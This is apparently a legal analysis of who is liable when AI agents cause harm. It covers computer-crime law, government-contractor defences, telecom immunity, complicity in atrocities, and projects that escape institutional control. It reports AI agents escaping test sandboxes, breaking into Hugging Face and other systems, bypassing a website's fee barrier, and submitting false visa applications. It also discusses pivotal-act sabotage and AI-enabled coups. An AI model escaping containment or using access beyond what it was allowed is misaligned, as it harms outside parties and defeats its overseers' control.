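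The listed harms include $5,000 in losses within a year, physical injury, and damage to a government computer used for national security. The Act applies to nearly every computer connected to the internet, including computers abroad if their use affects American commerce.

Its application to AI agents became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to stay in a sealed test environment, but they found a flaw in its one link to the outside. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for solutions to the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that this would plainly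 have been a crime if a person had knowingly done it.

**Access.** Only a "person" can violate the Act, which defines the term to include companies but not software. In August, the Ninth Circuit became the first appeals court to consider AI agents under the Act, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Amazon had sued Perplexity over a browser whose AI assistant could shop on Amazon for the user. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, with the help of a tool. A tool can't itself "access" a computer under the Act, "[h]owever advanced it is", according to an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

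This decision helps companies whose customers direct the agent, but it may hurt OpenAI, because no customer sent the agents to Hugging Face. If the agents are only tools, only OpenAI could have used them. The court limited its ruling to Perplexity's assistant, and ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that it did not decide whether a developer could control an agent closely enough to have "accessed" a computer through it. A developer that runs the agents on its own machines, sets their task and chooses their safeguards may well have that much control.

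**Intent.** The developer must also have intended the access. Stockopedia reports that at the argument in the Amazon case, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Under current law the answer hardly matters, because an agent isn't a person and prosecutors need a human being who had the intent. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. OpenAI's staff did intend the models to attack something, but the target was inside the sandbox.

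Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that prosecutors could get around this by charging OpenAI with recklessly causing damage, since it had deliberately weakened the safeguards on a capable hacking model that had a link to the outside world. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, which OpenAI can deny. Prosecutors would also have to show damage, which the Act defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying five datasets doesn't qualify, although planting malicious files might.

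The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why nobody had charged OpenAI. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), he compares the attack to the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab". Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program in 1988 that disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), even though he had not meant to cause the damage.

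The comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had tried to contain its agents, whereas Morris put the worm on the network himself and meant it to enter computers that weren't his. He misjudged only how fast it would copy itself. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court let a case proceed over a remote software update that Porsche had sent deliberately and that had allegedly damaged a vehicle's system. Both precedents cover someone who enters a computer on purpose and causes more harm than he expected.

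California alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. In a criminal case, the crucial question of fact is which of the two it did. If a manager saw that agents were entering other people's computers and let the test go on, a jury could find that he intended them to continue. He would face nearly the same risk of conviction if he strongly suspected it and avoided looking at the logs, because courts treat deliberate blindness as knowledge. If everyone missed the signs, the company was negligent, and negligence is not enough for any of the offences in the table.

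Developers find it harder to claim ignorance after repeated incidents. California alleges that another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during training on 20 September, and that the company detected this within minutes but the run continued for about two hours before human reviewers stopped it. Anthropic had a better excuse for the first of its own incidents, in which models broke into three organisations. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. The next developer to make that mistake will already know about this incident, so its excuse will be weaker.

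President Trump's June order, which tells prosecutors to prioritise AI-assisted hacking, doesn't change this analysis. A president can change how often prosecutors bring a charge but not what they have to prove, so Cohen and colleagues overstate the order's effect when they write that companies may now face liability "that did not exist just a few months ago". They give sound practical advice, though, that a developer should record why it weakened a safeguard, what it relied on to contain the model and who approved the decision. Such a record can rebut a charge of recklessness, but it can also be used to convict a manager who approved a test after engineers had told him the model would escape.

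**Authorisation.** Some of the 2026 incidents involved websites that anyone may visit. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports that the Super Intelligence Force called Anthropic's incidents "unauthorised and fraudulent" use of government and other systems. According to MeriTalk, the force's head, Jay Clayton, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

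But filling in a public form is not hacking, and the State Department said that Anthropic's model had not compromised or hacked its systems. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to use a computer doesn't break the Act by using it for an improper purpose. Making a false statement to the government is a separate crime, but only if the person making it knows it is false. Here the model alone produced the false applications, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about them at the time.

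Sky TG24's *Modello IA di Anthropic invia falsa segnalazione su omicidio irrisolto* (2026) reports that an Anthropic agent exploited a design flaw in a state government's website to get public data without paying the usual fee. Because the agent got past a barrier, this looks much more like unauthorised access than the visa forms do, even though the data were public and the fee was probably small.

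*Van Buren* also helps the concealed team. If its members are allowed to use their employer's data centre, training a secret model there may breach their contracts but is probably not hacking. It probably would be hacking if they used a colleague's password or got into servers closed to them.

### Other countries' answers

British law leaves a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, long before autonomous agents. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be a crime. Such an offence would solve the problem of intent by punishing the decision to run the system. It would need careful limits, because a researcher who publishes a useful security tool also takes some risk that others will misuse it.

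Australian law goes further on corporate blame. California alleges that OpenAI's agents accessed foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and its complaint also cites incidents involving Australian government websites. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a court can attribute intent or recklessness to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, so prosecutors need not identify a guilty engineer. But an employee, officer or legal agent of the company must still have committed the physical act, and an AI agent is probably none of these. A court might instead treat the engineer who started the test as the person who acted.

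### Civil cases after Hugging Face

The public cases against OpenAI over the attack have been civil. California sued the company on 16 November, and neither NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentioned a criminal charge.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The higher figure counts losses of control,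 not successful attacks. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem every major developer has identified.

California does not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. California can argue that OpenAI also knew what its models could do. But a public nuisance must affect a considerable number of people. Lead paint was in a great many houses, while the Hugging Face attack mainly hurt one company, so the state has to rely heavily on the other incidents and on what might happen next.

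The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI's two corporate entities would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for a company of that size. The state could claim many more violations, for instance by counting every customer who saw a misleading claim. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices. But the injunction could matter most, because a judge who orders OpenAI not to train certain models without specified safeguards would in effect create a licence condition for one company.

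A nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, had already sued in the same court in late September. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the group wants a court order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. The group says the attack harmed it by forcing it to spend time and money explaining the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The claimed harm is indirect, but California's highest court has accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient injury in some unfair competition cases.

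Hugging Face has the most direct claim. The hacking statute lets a victim sue within two years if it has lost, for example, $5,000, and the cost of investigating an intrusion counts as a loss. But Hugging Face would also have to prove intentional access, because it can sue only over a "violation" of the statute. The statute also bars suits for negligent software design. A claim under ordinary negligence law would avoid both problems, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left such claims open in the Amazon case.

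The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone meant to hack. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of that kind, so the most likely outcome is a settlement with binding promises about safeguards, with fines if the company breaks them.

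### The exemption for police and spies

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by American police or intelligence agencies. Without this exemption, an FBI agent who searched a suspect's server with a warrant might be committing a crime.

Suppose the independent group uses its model to disable the servers of a gang that locks hospitals' files and demands money, then offers the model to the FBI. The group has probably committed the offence of intentionally damaging computers, which carries a maximum of ten years in prison, even though its targets are criminals, because the Act protects computers regardless of who owns them. Gangs also often work through computers they have hijacked from innocent people, so the group may have damaged those as well.

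The exemption doesn't help the group, because it covers the activity of an agency and no agency was involved in the attack. The FBI can't supply the missing authority by accepting the model afterwards. In *United States v. Jarrett* (2003), a hacker had broken into Jarrett's computer, found images of child abuse and sent them to the police. Jarrett argued that the evidence should be thrown out because the hacker was working for the government. The appeals court disagreed and held that friendly emails from an FBI agent after the search could not retroactively make the hacker a government agent. The case concerned evidence rather than the hacker's own guilt, but the same reasoning about timing defeats the group's claim to the exemption.

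The group might plead necessity if the gang was about to shut down a hospital's ventilators and there was no time to call anyone. Courts rarely accept that defence, and only where the accused had no lawful alternative. A group that spent a week planning its attack had one, because it had time to call the FBI.

It would be much safer to offer the model first. In 2023 the FBI obtained court approval to take over Qakbot, a network of more than 700,000 infected computers, and remove the malware from them. If the group had helped with such an operation under the FBI's direction, its work would probably have counted as part of the agency's activity. The exemption doesn't mention volunteers or contractors, so the group should ask for written instructions and a copy of the court order before starting.

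The exemption names only American police and intelligence agencies, so it wouldn't cover work for a British service, and it doesn't change the law of the country where the servers are. It doesn't mention the armed forces either. American military hackers rely on separate legal authority, and a developer working with them should find out what that is.

Prosecutors may still decide not to charge the group, especially if the FBI wants its help. Even then, the dentist can sue the group for the cost of restoring her computers.

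## Liability for what the state does with the system

A person injured by an agency's use of an AI system may find it easier to sue the developer than the agency. The United States is immune from lawsuits except where Congress has agreed to them. The main exception, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, lets people sue over federal employees' negligence, but it excludes claims over officials' policy judgements and the military's combat activities in wartime. Contractors don't share this immunity and must rely on narrower protections. A developer needs them only if the victim has a valid claim, for example because the developer was careless or sold a defective product, and courts have not settled whether a model counts as a product.

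### Following the government's instructions

A government contractor's basic protection comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The company built dikes in the Missouri River for the government, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsleys' land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government had the legal power to order the work and the company had stayed within its instructions. A contractor is not protected if it exceeds its authority, or if the government never validly gave it that authority.

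In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to shield a Navy contractor from a claim that it had broken both federal law and the Navy's instructions. The Navy had hired the contractor, an advertising firm, to send recruiting texts to young people who had agreed to receive them, but the texts also went to people who had not.

To illustrate invalid authority, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) cites the case of Captain Little, which the Court decided in 1804. Little seized a Danish ship on orders from the Secretary of the Navy that went further than Congress had allowed. He had to pay the owner damages although he had acted in good faith. A developer that retrains its model because a cabinet secretary demands it could likewise be liable for damages if no statute supports the demand.

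The protection also comes late. Detainees sued GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado for the government, for making them clean without pay and paying them a dollar a day for other work. GEO argued that its contract required both policies, but the trial judge found that the company had devised them itself. In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that GEO could not appeal that ruling until the trial court had finished the case, because *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A developer may therefore spend years handing over documents about its model before an appeals court considers the defence, and many companies would rather settle.

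The *Yearsley* defence is strongest when the harm is exactly what the government asked for. If an agency lawfully orders a developer to disable a particular server and the server's owner sues, the developer has a good defence. The defence is weaker if the model disables the wrong server, because nobody requested that harm. *Yearsley* therefore protects developers least against unexpected behaviour, which is also what makes AI systems hard to insure.

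### Design defects in a model nobody fully specified

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) gives makers of military equipment a separate defence. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash at sea but drowned in the aircraft. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court held by five votes to four that state law can't make a supplier pay for a design defect if the supplier satisfies three conditions:

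- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that military design involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess officials who make that choice. The defence therefore applies only if an official actually made the choice. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens, so the defence doesn't apply. An agency that buys the ordinary commercial version of a chatbot is in much the same position.

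A developer that builds a special military version has a better chance of succeeding with the defence. If the contract requires a model that never refuses to draw up target lists, and a victim argues that a safe model would have refused, the defence should succeed because the government chose that feature. But if the model mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher, the specifications probably don't cover the mistake. The Court gave the example of an order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction, where state law can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature.

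The agency's approval of the weights is a weak argument for the developer. Weights are more precise than any engineering drawing, but nobody can tell from billions of numbers that the model will misread an ambulance. An agreed error rate would be a more useful specification. Suppose the army accepts a model that misidentifies up to 2 per cent of vehicles, knowing that a more cautious model would be too slow. If the model checks 10,000 vehicles and gets 180 wrong, it has met the specification, and the army has made the kind of trade-off that *Boyle* protects. If it gets 400 wrong, the defence fails.

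The Court required a warning so that suppliers would not benefit from hiding what they know. But a developer that never runs a test has no result to disclose. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the defence protects a supplier that missed even an obvious defect, as long as an official gave the plans "perhaps no more than a rubber stamp". His objection is stronger for AI than for helicopters, because much of the work of making a model safe is searching for bad behaviour that its designers did not intend.

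*Hencely* limits a broader defence that some lower courts had built on *Boyle*. Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, employed a man who turned out to be a Taliban operative. In 2016 he killed five people with a bomb he had made partly with tools borrowed at work. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, was left permanently disabled and sued Fluor. The Army had found that Fluor failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required. A lower court dismissed the case because it arose from combat activities. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three because the military had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's alleged failures.

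Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that a trial would draw state judges and juries into military decisions, such as the policy of hiring Afghans to stabilise the country. His concern is reasonable because Fluor will naturally try to blame the Army, which had vetted the bomber. The majority's rule still seems better, since a contractor that ignores the military's safety instructions can hardly claim to be protecting the military's judgement. If a developer's engineers run a model for an army at war and skip a check that the contract requires, they will have little room under *Hencely* to use the war as a defence.

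Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that defence contractors will reconsider their prices and the risks they accept. Congress could also change the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...* (2026) notes that Congress has already passed a law protecting contractors from lawsuits over atomic weapons tests. No similar law protects AI developers.

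### Orders and indemnities

A company that obeys an order under the Defense Production Act has protection that it wouldn't have under *Yearsley*. Under section 707, nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act that results from complying with such an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Such a rule would have helped Captain Little. A developer that expects lawsuits may therefore prefer a formal order to a voluntary sale, even if it is willing to supply the model.

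Section 707 is most clearly useful as a defence against claims by customers whose orders are delayed. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied it to an aircraft maker that delivered airliners late because it gave priority to military work during the Vietnam War. A developer that slows its commercial service to fill a rated order could make the same argument. It is less clear how far the section covers injuries caused by a product, and it probably wouldn't excuse careless choices that the order left to the developer.

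The Supreme Court held in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996) that section 707 provides a defence to a lawsuit but no right to repayment from the Treasury. Chemical companies had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military under compulsory orders, and in 1984 they settled veterans' claims for $180 million. Two of them asked the government to reimburse their shares, and the Court rejected their claim.

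A developer that wants the government to cover its losses needs a promise to do so, called an indemnity. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows defence agencies to give one even though officials normally can't promise unlimited sums that Congress has not approved. The risk must be "unusually hazardous or nuclear", the contract must define it, and a senior official must approve the indemnity. The standard clause covers losses beyond the contractor's insurance, except those that the contractor's principal officials cause through wilful misconduct or bad faith.

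The hard part for an AI developer is defining the risk, because the developer has to predict the accident. A clause about a model breaking into outside computers would cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but not one in which a model picks the wrong target. An indemnity that covers the accident is fairer to victims than immunity, because they can still sue and collect damages, and the public pays for a risk that its government chose to take. However, a developer with little to lose has less reason to be careful.

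### The telephone companies

The closest precedent for a technology company secretly helping the state is the surveillance that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international communications without a warrant, and telephone companies helped. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, and customers began to sue the companies. The Ninth Circuit's *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2011) dealt with 33 of these cases, including the best known, *Hepting v. AT&T*. The customers alleged that the companies had given the NSA direct access to nearly all communications passing through their American facilities.

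The companies could have protected themselves at the start. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-511* (1978) barred lawsuits against carriers that assisted "in accordance with the terms of an order or certification", meaning a court order or a senior official's written statement that the law required no warrant. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that one company, Qwest, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records because it doubted that this was legal without court approval.

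The government asked the trial court to dismiss Hepting's case to protect state secrets. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused. He also refused to give AT&T immunity, because he thought no reasonable company could have believed that the alleged dragnet was legal. The wiretapping statute allows damages of at least $10,000 for each victim, so a class of one million customers could have claimed $10 billion.

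Congress protected the companies from these lawsuits in July 2008. The Senate intelligence committee argued that private firms might refuse lawful requests if the lawsuits went ahead. It also found that the companies had received regular letters saying that the president had authorised the programme. All but one of the letters added that the Attorney General considered it lawful, and the other cited the president's own lawyer instead.

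Section 802 of the new act required courts to dismiss a lawsuit if the Attorney General certified that one of five grounds applied. Three covered help given under a court order or another recognised legal document, and one covered companies that had not helped at all. The remaining ground, which fitted the NSA programme closely, covered counterterrorism surveillance that the president had authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007. The company had to have a written request saying that the activity was authorised and "determined to be lawful", but the surveillance did not actually have to be lawful.

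A judge could reject the certificate only if it lacked the support of substantial evidence, and could examine classified evidence without showing it to the customers. The act also bars the states from investigating or penalising a provider for such assistance, under the U.S. Code's *Preemption* section.

The government's only ground for dismissing *In Re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* was Section 802, according to Walker (2009), who dismissed the cases that June. Cindy Cohn, legal director of the digital rights group EFF, which represented customers, objected that the law took away innocent people's claims without due process. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law in December 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the customers' appeal in 2012.

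The law left claims against the government intact, and on the same day the Ninth Circuit revived a separate lawsuit against it, as Claims Journal's *U.S. Court Upholds Telecom Immunity for Surveillance* (2011) reports. That case ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful. Secrecy made it nearly impossible for the customers to hold officials responsible, so immunity for the companies removed the more promising of their two routes.

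The companies were exposed to liability for more than three years, and their letters did not protect them until Congress changed the law. An AI developer can't count on the same protection, because the ground that Congress wrote for the NSA programme covers only past surveillance and the other grounds require a particular kind of order or legal document. A developer that sells a model for searching intercepted messages under an ordinary contract may have neither. It should still ask for a written statement that the use is lawful, which would be evidence of good faith and is what Congress looked for in 2008.

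### Complicity in serious crimes

Immunity from civil lawsuits does not protect executives from prosecution. Under international criminal law, a supplier can be guilty of aiding a customer's atrocities if the supplies made a substantial difference, but courts disagree about the state of mind required. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda convicted people who knew they were assisting a crime. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty requires that an accomplice act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, although another clause covers some knowing contributions to a group's crime. An executive who knows what his customer is doing but cares only about the money is guilty under the knowledge test but may be innocent under the purpose test.

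The classic case is the Zyklon B trial, which a British military court held in Hamburg in March 1946. Bruno Tesch's firm supplied the SS with Zyklon B, a poison gas ordinarily used to kill lice and other pests. The court's legal adviser said the prosecution had to prove that the SS had killed people with the gas, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew about the killing. The court convicted Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and the British hanged both men. The court acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician who had no influence over the sales.

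Two years later an American tribunal acquitted directors of the chemical company IG Farben who sat on the board of another Zyklon B supplier. The tribunal found that large shipments to concentration camps did not prove the directors knew about the murders, because crowded camps also needed disinfecting. In both trials the verdicts depended on what each defendant knew and what power he had over the supply.

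An AI developer that hosts its model may know much more about what its customer is doing than a chemical supplier would, because it may be able to see the customer's requests in its logs. It can also cut off access. If the customer runs its own copy, the developer can more plausibly argue that it did not know about the use and could not have stopped it. That gives a cynical company a reason to prefer supplying a copy, though deliberately avoiding knowledge of the use will not necessarily protect it from liability.

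The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) has removed most of the civil risk in American courts. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, alleged that Cisco had designed a custom surveillance system that helped the Chinese authorities find and torture them. They also alleged that Cisco had promoted the system as useful for suppressing Falun Gong and that its engineers in California kept improving it.

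The Court never decided whether this was true. It held in June 2026 that judges cannot create new claims for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal courts. It also held that the separate statute on torture does not cover people who merely aid a torturer. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) says the ruling "largely closed that door" to such cases against companies.

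But the ruling concerns who may sue, so it doesn't make complicity legal or settle whether complicity requires purpose or only knowledge. Prosecutors can still charge executives with aiding torture or war crimes, and foreign courts can apply their own law. Dutch courts, for example, convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. Executives whose company builds a model to help a foreign police force find dissidents have more reason to worry about being arrested when they travel to Europe than about a lawsuit in California.

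### When a lawful customer breaks the law

Suppose the open company hosts its model for a federal investigative agency under a contract that allows all lawful uses. One of its engineers discovers that the agency is searching the private messages of 50,000 Americans, and an official admits to her that investigators intercepted them without the necessary warrants. Until then, the company had a strong defence, because it was selling an ordinary service to a lawful customer. The wiretapping statute punishes someone for using an intercepted message only if he knows, or has reason to know, that the interception was illegal, and the official's admission gives the company reason to know.

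If the company continues and a court finds that it is using the messages along with the agency, the minimum damages of $10,000 each come to $500 million. The company cannot rely on *Yearsley*, because the agency had no valid authority to pass on, and *Boyle* is irrelevant because the model is working as designed. An indemnity may also fail, because senior managers chose to continue. Those managers could also face criminal charges, especially if they let engineers tune the model to search the messages better.

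However, the company may have misunderstood the law, or there may be a secret court order that the official did not know about. The company should ask the agency's lawyers for the legal basis in writing and suspend its work on the messages while it waits. A valid court order would normally settle the matter, but an official's assurance gives less protection. It may defeat a criminal charge if the company reasonably relied on it, but the telephone companies had assurances too, and Walker still let Hepting's case proceed.

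If the company gets no good answer, it should stop this use without interrupting the agency's other work. A contract for lawful uses doesn't entitle the agency to unlawful ones. The company should give notice before it cuts anything off, because the president's June memorandum treats an unannounced shutdown as a threat to national security. The company has a duty to keep working during a dispute, but not to commit a crime. If it stops and is wrong about the law, the agency can terminate the contract for default. If the agency runs its own copy of the model, the company can't stop the searches, but it can refuse to provide updates and technical help for them.

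Stopping protects the company but not the people whose messages the agency is reading. American law imposes no general duty to report a customer's crime, though actively concealing a federal felony is a crime. The company should nevertheless report the searches to the agency's inspector general or to a congressional committee with authority over the agency. Federal law protects contractors' employees from retaliation for many such reports, with separate rules for intelligence work, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will get further contracts. If the programme is classified, the engineer must report to someone cleared to hear about it. If she goes to a newspaper instead, she could face prosecution under the espionage laws even though the searches were illegal.

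## Projects outside legitimate control, and who can oversee them

The agency in that example had a valid contract and a lawful mission, but nobody responsible for supervising it knew that its investigators were skipping warrants. A project can therefore belong to the state and still lack legitimate institutional control. Three tests help to identify a project that lacks this control, whoever owns it.

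A project passes the authority test if a law or a valid contract gives some body power over it. It passes the knowledge test if the people who hold that power learn what the project does early enough to act. It passes the control test if they can stop or correct the project, and if its staff will obey them.

A project needs to pass all three tests. A board whose engineers hide a model by falsifying the computing records has authority over that model but doesn't know it exists. A senator who hears about a secret programme but may not discuss it with anyone can do little about it. Someone with a stolen administrator's password can shut down a data centre but has no right to.

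These tests are matters of degree, because no board or minister knows everything. Passing them doesn't make a project wise or decent, since a legislature can knowingly approve something terrible.

### A state project that failed the tests

In October 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency involved in intelligence from spending money to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. President Ronald Reagan signed the ban but still wanted to help the Contras. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, turned to Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and Secord's business partner, Albert Hakim. Secord and Hakim ran a network of companies, Swiss bank accounts and aircraft known as "the Enterprise".

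Private donors and foreign governments paid for much of the Contras' support, and in 1986 the Enterprise also sold American missiles to Iran at a large mark-up. Congressional investigators later calculated that the Enterprise had taken in nearly $48 million. The Iranian sales made a profit of about $16 million, of which less than $4 million reached the Contras. The bookkeeping was poor. A $10 million donation from the Sultan of Brunei went to a stranger because the account number was wrong.

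John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, testified that he had approved the diversion of profits from the Iranian arms sales and deliberately not told the president. Congress didn't know either, because in January 1986 Reagan had ordered the CIA in writing not to inform it of the sales. According to North, the CIA director, William Casey, hoped to keep the Enterprise as a permanent "off-the-shelf" organisation for covert operations. Casey died before he could testify, so the claim rests on North's word.

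No law allowed officials to run the Enterprise, and the people entitled to supervise them did not know where the money was going. The failure of control was the most serious, because Congress's best way to stop a policy is to refuse to pay for it, and the Enterprise made that refusal ineffective.

Reagan's officials bypassed Congress when they had a lawful route to the same goal. A president who disagrees with Congress can try to change its mind. Reagan did, and in 1986 Congress approved $100 million for the Contras, but his officials did not wait for that approval. His defenders could point out that he had won 49 states in 1984, and that the ban arguably did not cover the National Security Council staff, but he could still seek approval from Congress.

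The scheme started to become public in October 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured a surviving crew member, Eugene Hasenfus. A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales a month later. Lawrence Walsh, an independent prosecutor, charged 14 people and convicted 11, mostly for offences such as lying to Congress. The ban itself carried no criminal penalty. Walsh also charged North, Poindexter, Secord and Hakim with conspiring to defraud the government, but had to drop that charge because the administration refused to release secret information needed for a trial.

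Secord and Hakim pleaded guilty to lesser offences and received probation. An appeals court overturned the convictions of North and Poindexter because the testimony they gave Congress under a promise of immunity might have influenced witnesses at their trials. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other defendants, two of them before trial. Only Thomas Clines, an associate of Secord, went to prison, and his convictions were for tax crimes.

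A model that can break into computer networks would make a similar scheme cheaper and harder to detect. The Enterprise needed planes and crews, and a crewman who survived a crash helped expose it. A few officials with a copy of the model could disrupt a foreign government from a rented data centre, and the main evidence would be logs that they could delete.

### The argument for handing it over

Many people would still prefer almost any elected government to a private holder of such a model. Their argument is roughly this:

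- A private group that can disable a country's networks has power over the public but does not answer to it.
- A government answers to the public through elections, a legislature and courts.
- The private group should therefore hand its model to the government.

The claim about private groups is strongest where a group plans to use its model to decide everyone's future. Some AI safety researchers have discussed a "pivotal act", an action that greatly improves the world's long-term prospects. Their usual example is one group using advanced AI to forcibly stop all rival AI projects before one of them causes a catastrophe.

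Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued against planning such acts in a 2022 essay, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He had in mind methods such as hacking competitors and destroying their data, which the network-breaking model could do. Much of his objection is that the plan does harm before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to sabotage its rivals has to recruit people who accept this, and they may have trouble trusting one another. Rivals who suspect the plan have reason to hide their own work, race ahead or strike first. Critch also thinks a group with such a system could use it to convince governments of the danger and help them enforce limits lawfully.

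Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the opposite view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks a careful developer gains nothing if a careless one destroys the world a few months later, so somebody has to stop all the others. His colleague Nate Soares doubts that warnings would persuade governments in time. He cites their failure to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after the COVID-19 pandemic.

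Soares's example is good, though the United States did restrict funding for some of that research in 2025. But a government's slowness doesn't give a private group authority over its competitors. The group could also be wrong about which project is dangerous, and outsiders would have no chance to say so before the damage was done. Critch's argument is stronger unless a catastrophe is both nearly certain and imminent, which a group that has consulted only its own members is poorly placed to judge.

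A government can stop a domestic project by law, with warrants and appeals, so it doesn't need sabotage, but it has no such authority over projects abroad. If the concealed team gives its model to an American agency that then destroys a Chinese developer's data centres, the agency has committed much the same pivotal act, and China may treat it as an attack by the United States.

### Secrecy inside companies and governments

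Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy leaves fewer experts able to spot signs that the developers are losing control of the system, and lets a small group gain more power before anyone else can object.

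Telling a few officials solves only part of this problem. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the same month, a ten-member committee of executives and government officials votes on whether to keep using a model that may be deceiving them. Neither the legislature nor the public takes part in the decision.

Developers can fairly reply that details of a powerful model help thieves and competitors. That justifies hiding the weights and the training methods, but not the model's existence, its most dangerous abilities or the rules for its use, which are mainly what supervisors need to know.

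*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, most directly challenges the claim that governments answer to the public. Coups have needed many helpers, and some have failed because soldiers or civil servants refused to take part. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and civil servants would remove that protection. The report identifies three dangers: systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to abilities that make a coup possible.

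Its scenarios include heads of state as well as company executives. An elected president might replace officers with military AI that obeys only him, or plan a way around the courts using a better model than anyone else has. Because the analysis concerns systems that don't yet exist, it can't show how likely any of this is. But it correctly identifies a weakness in the argument for handover. Elections restrain a leader partly because he expects other people to enforce the result, and a handover could give him the means to govern without those people.

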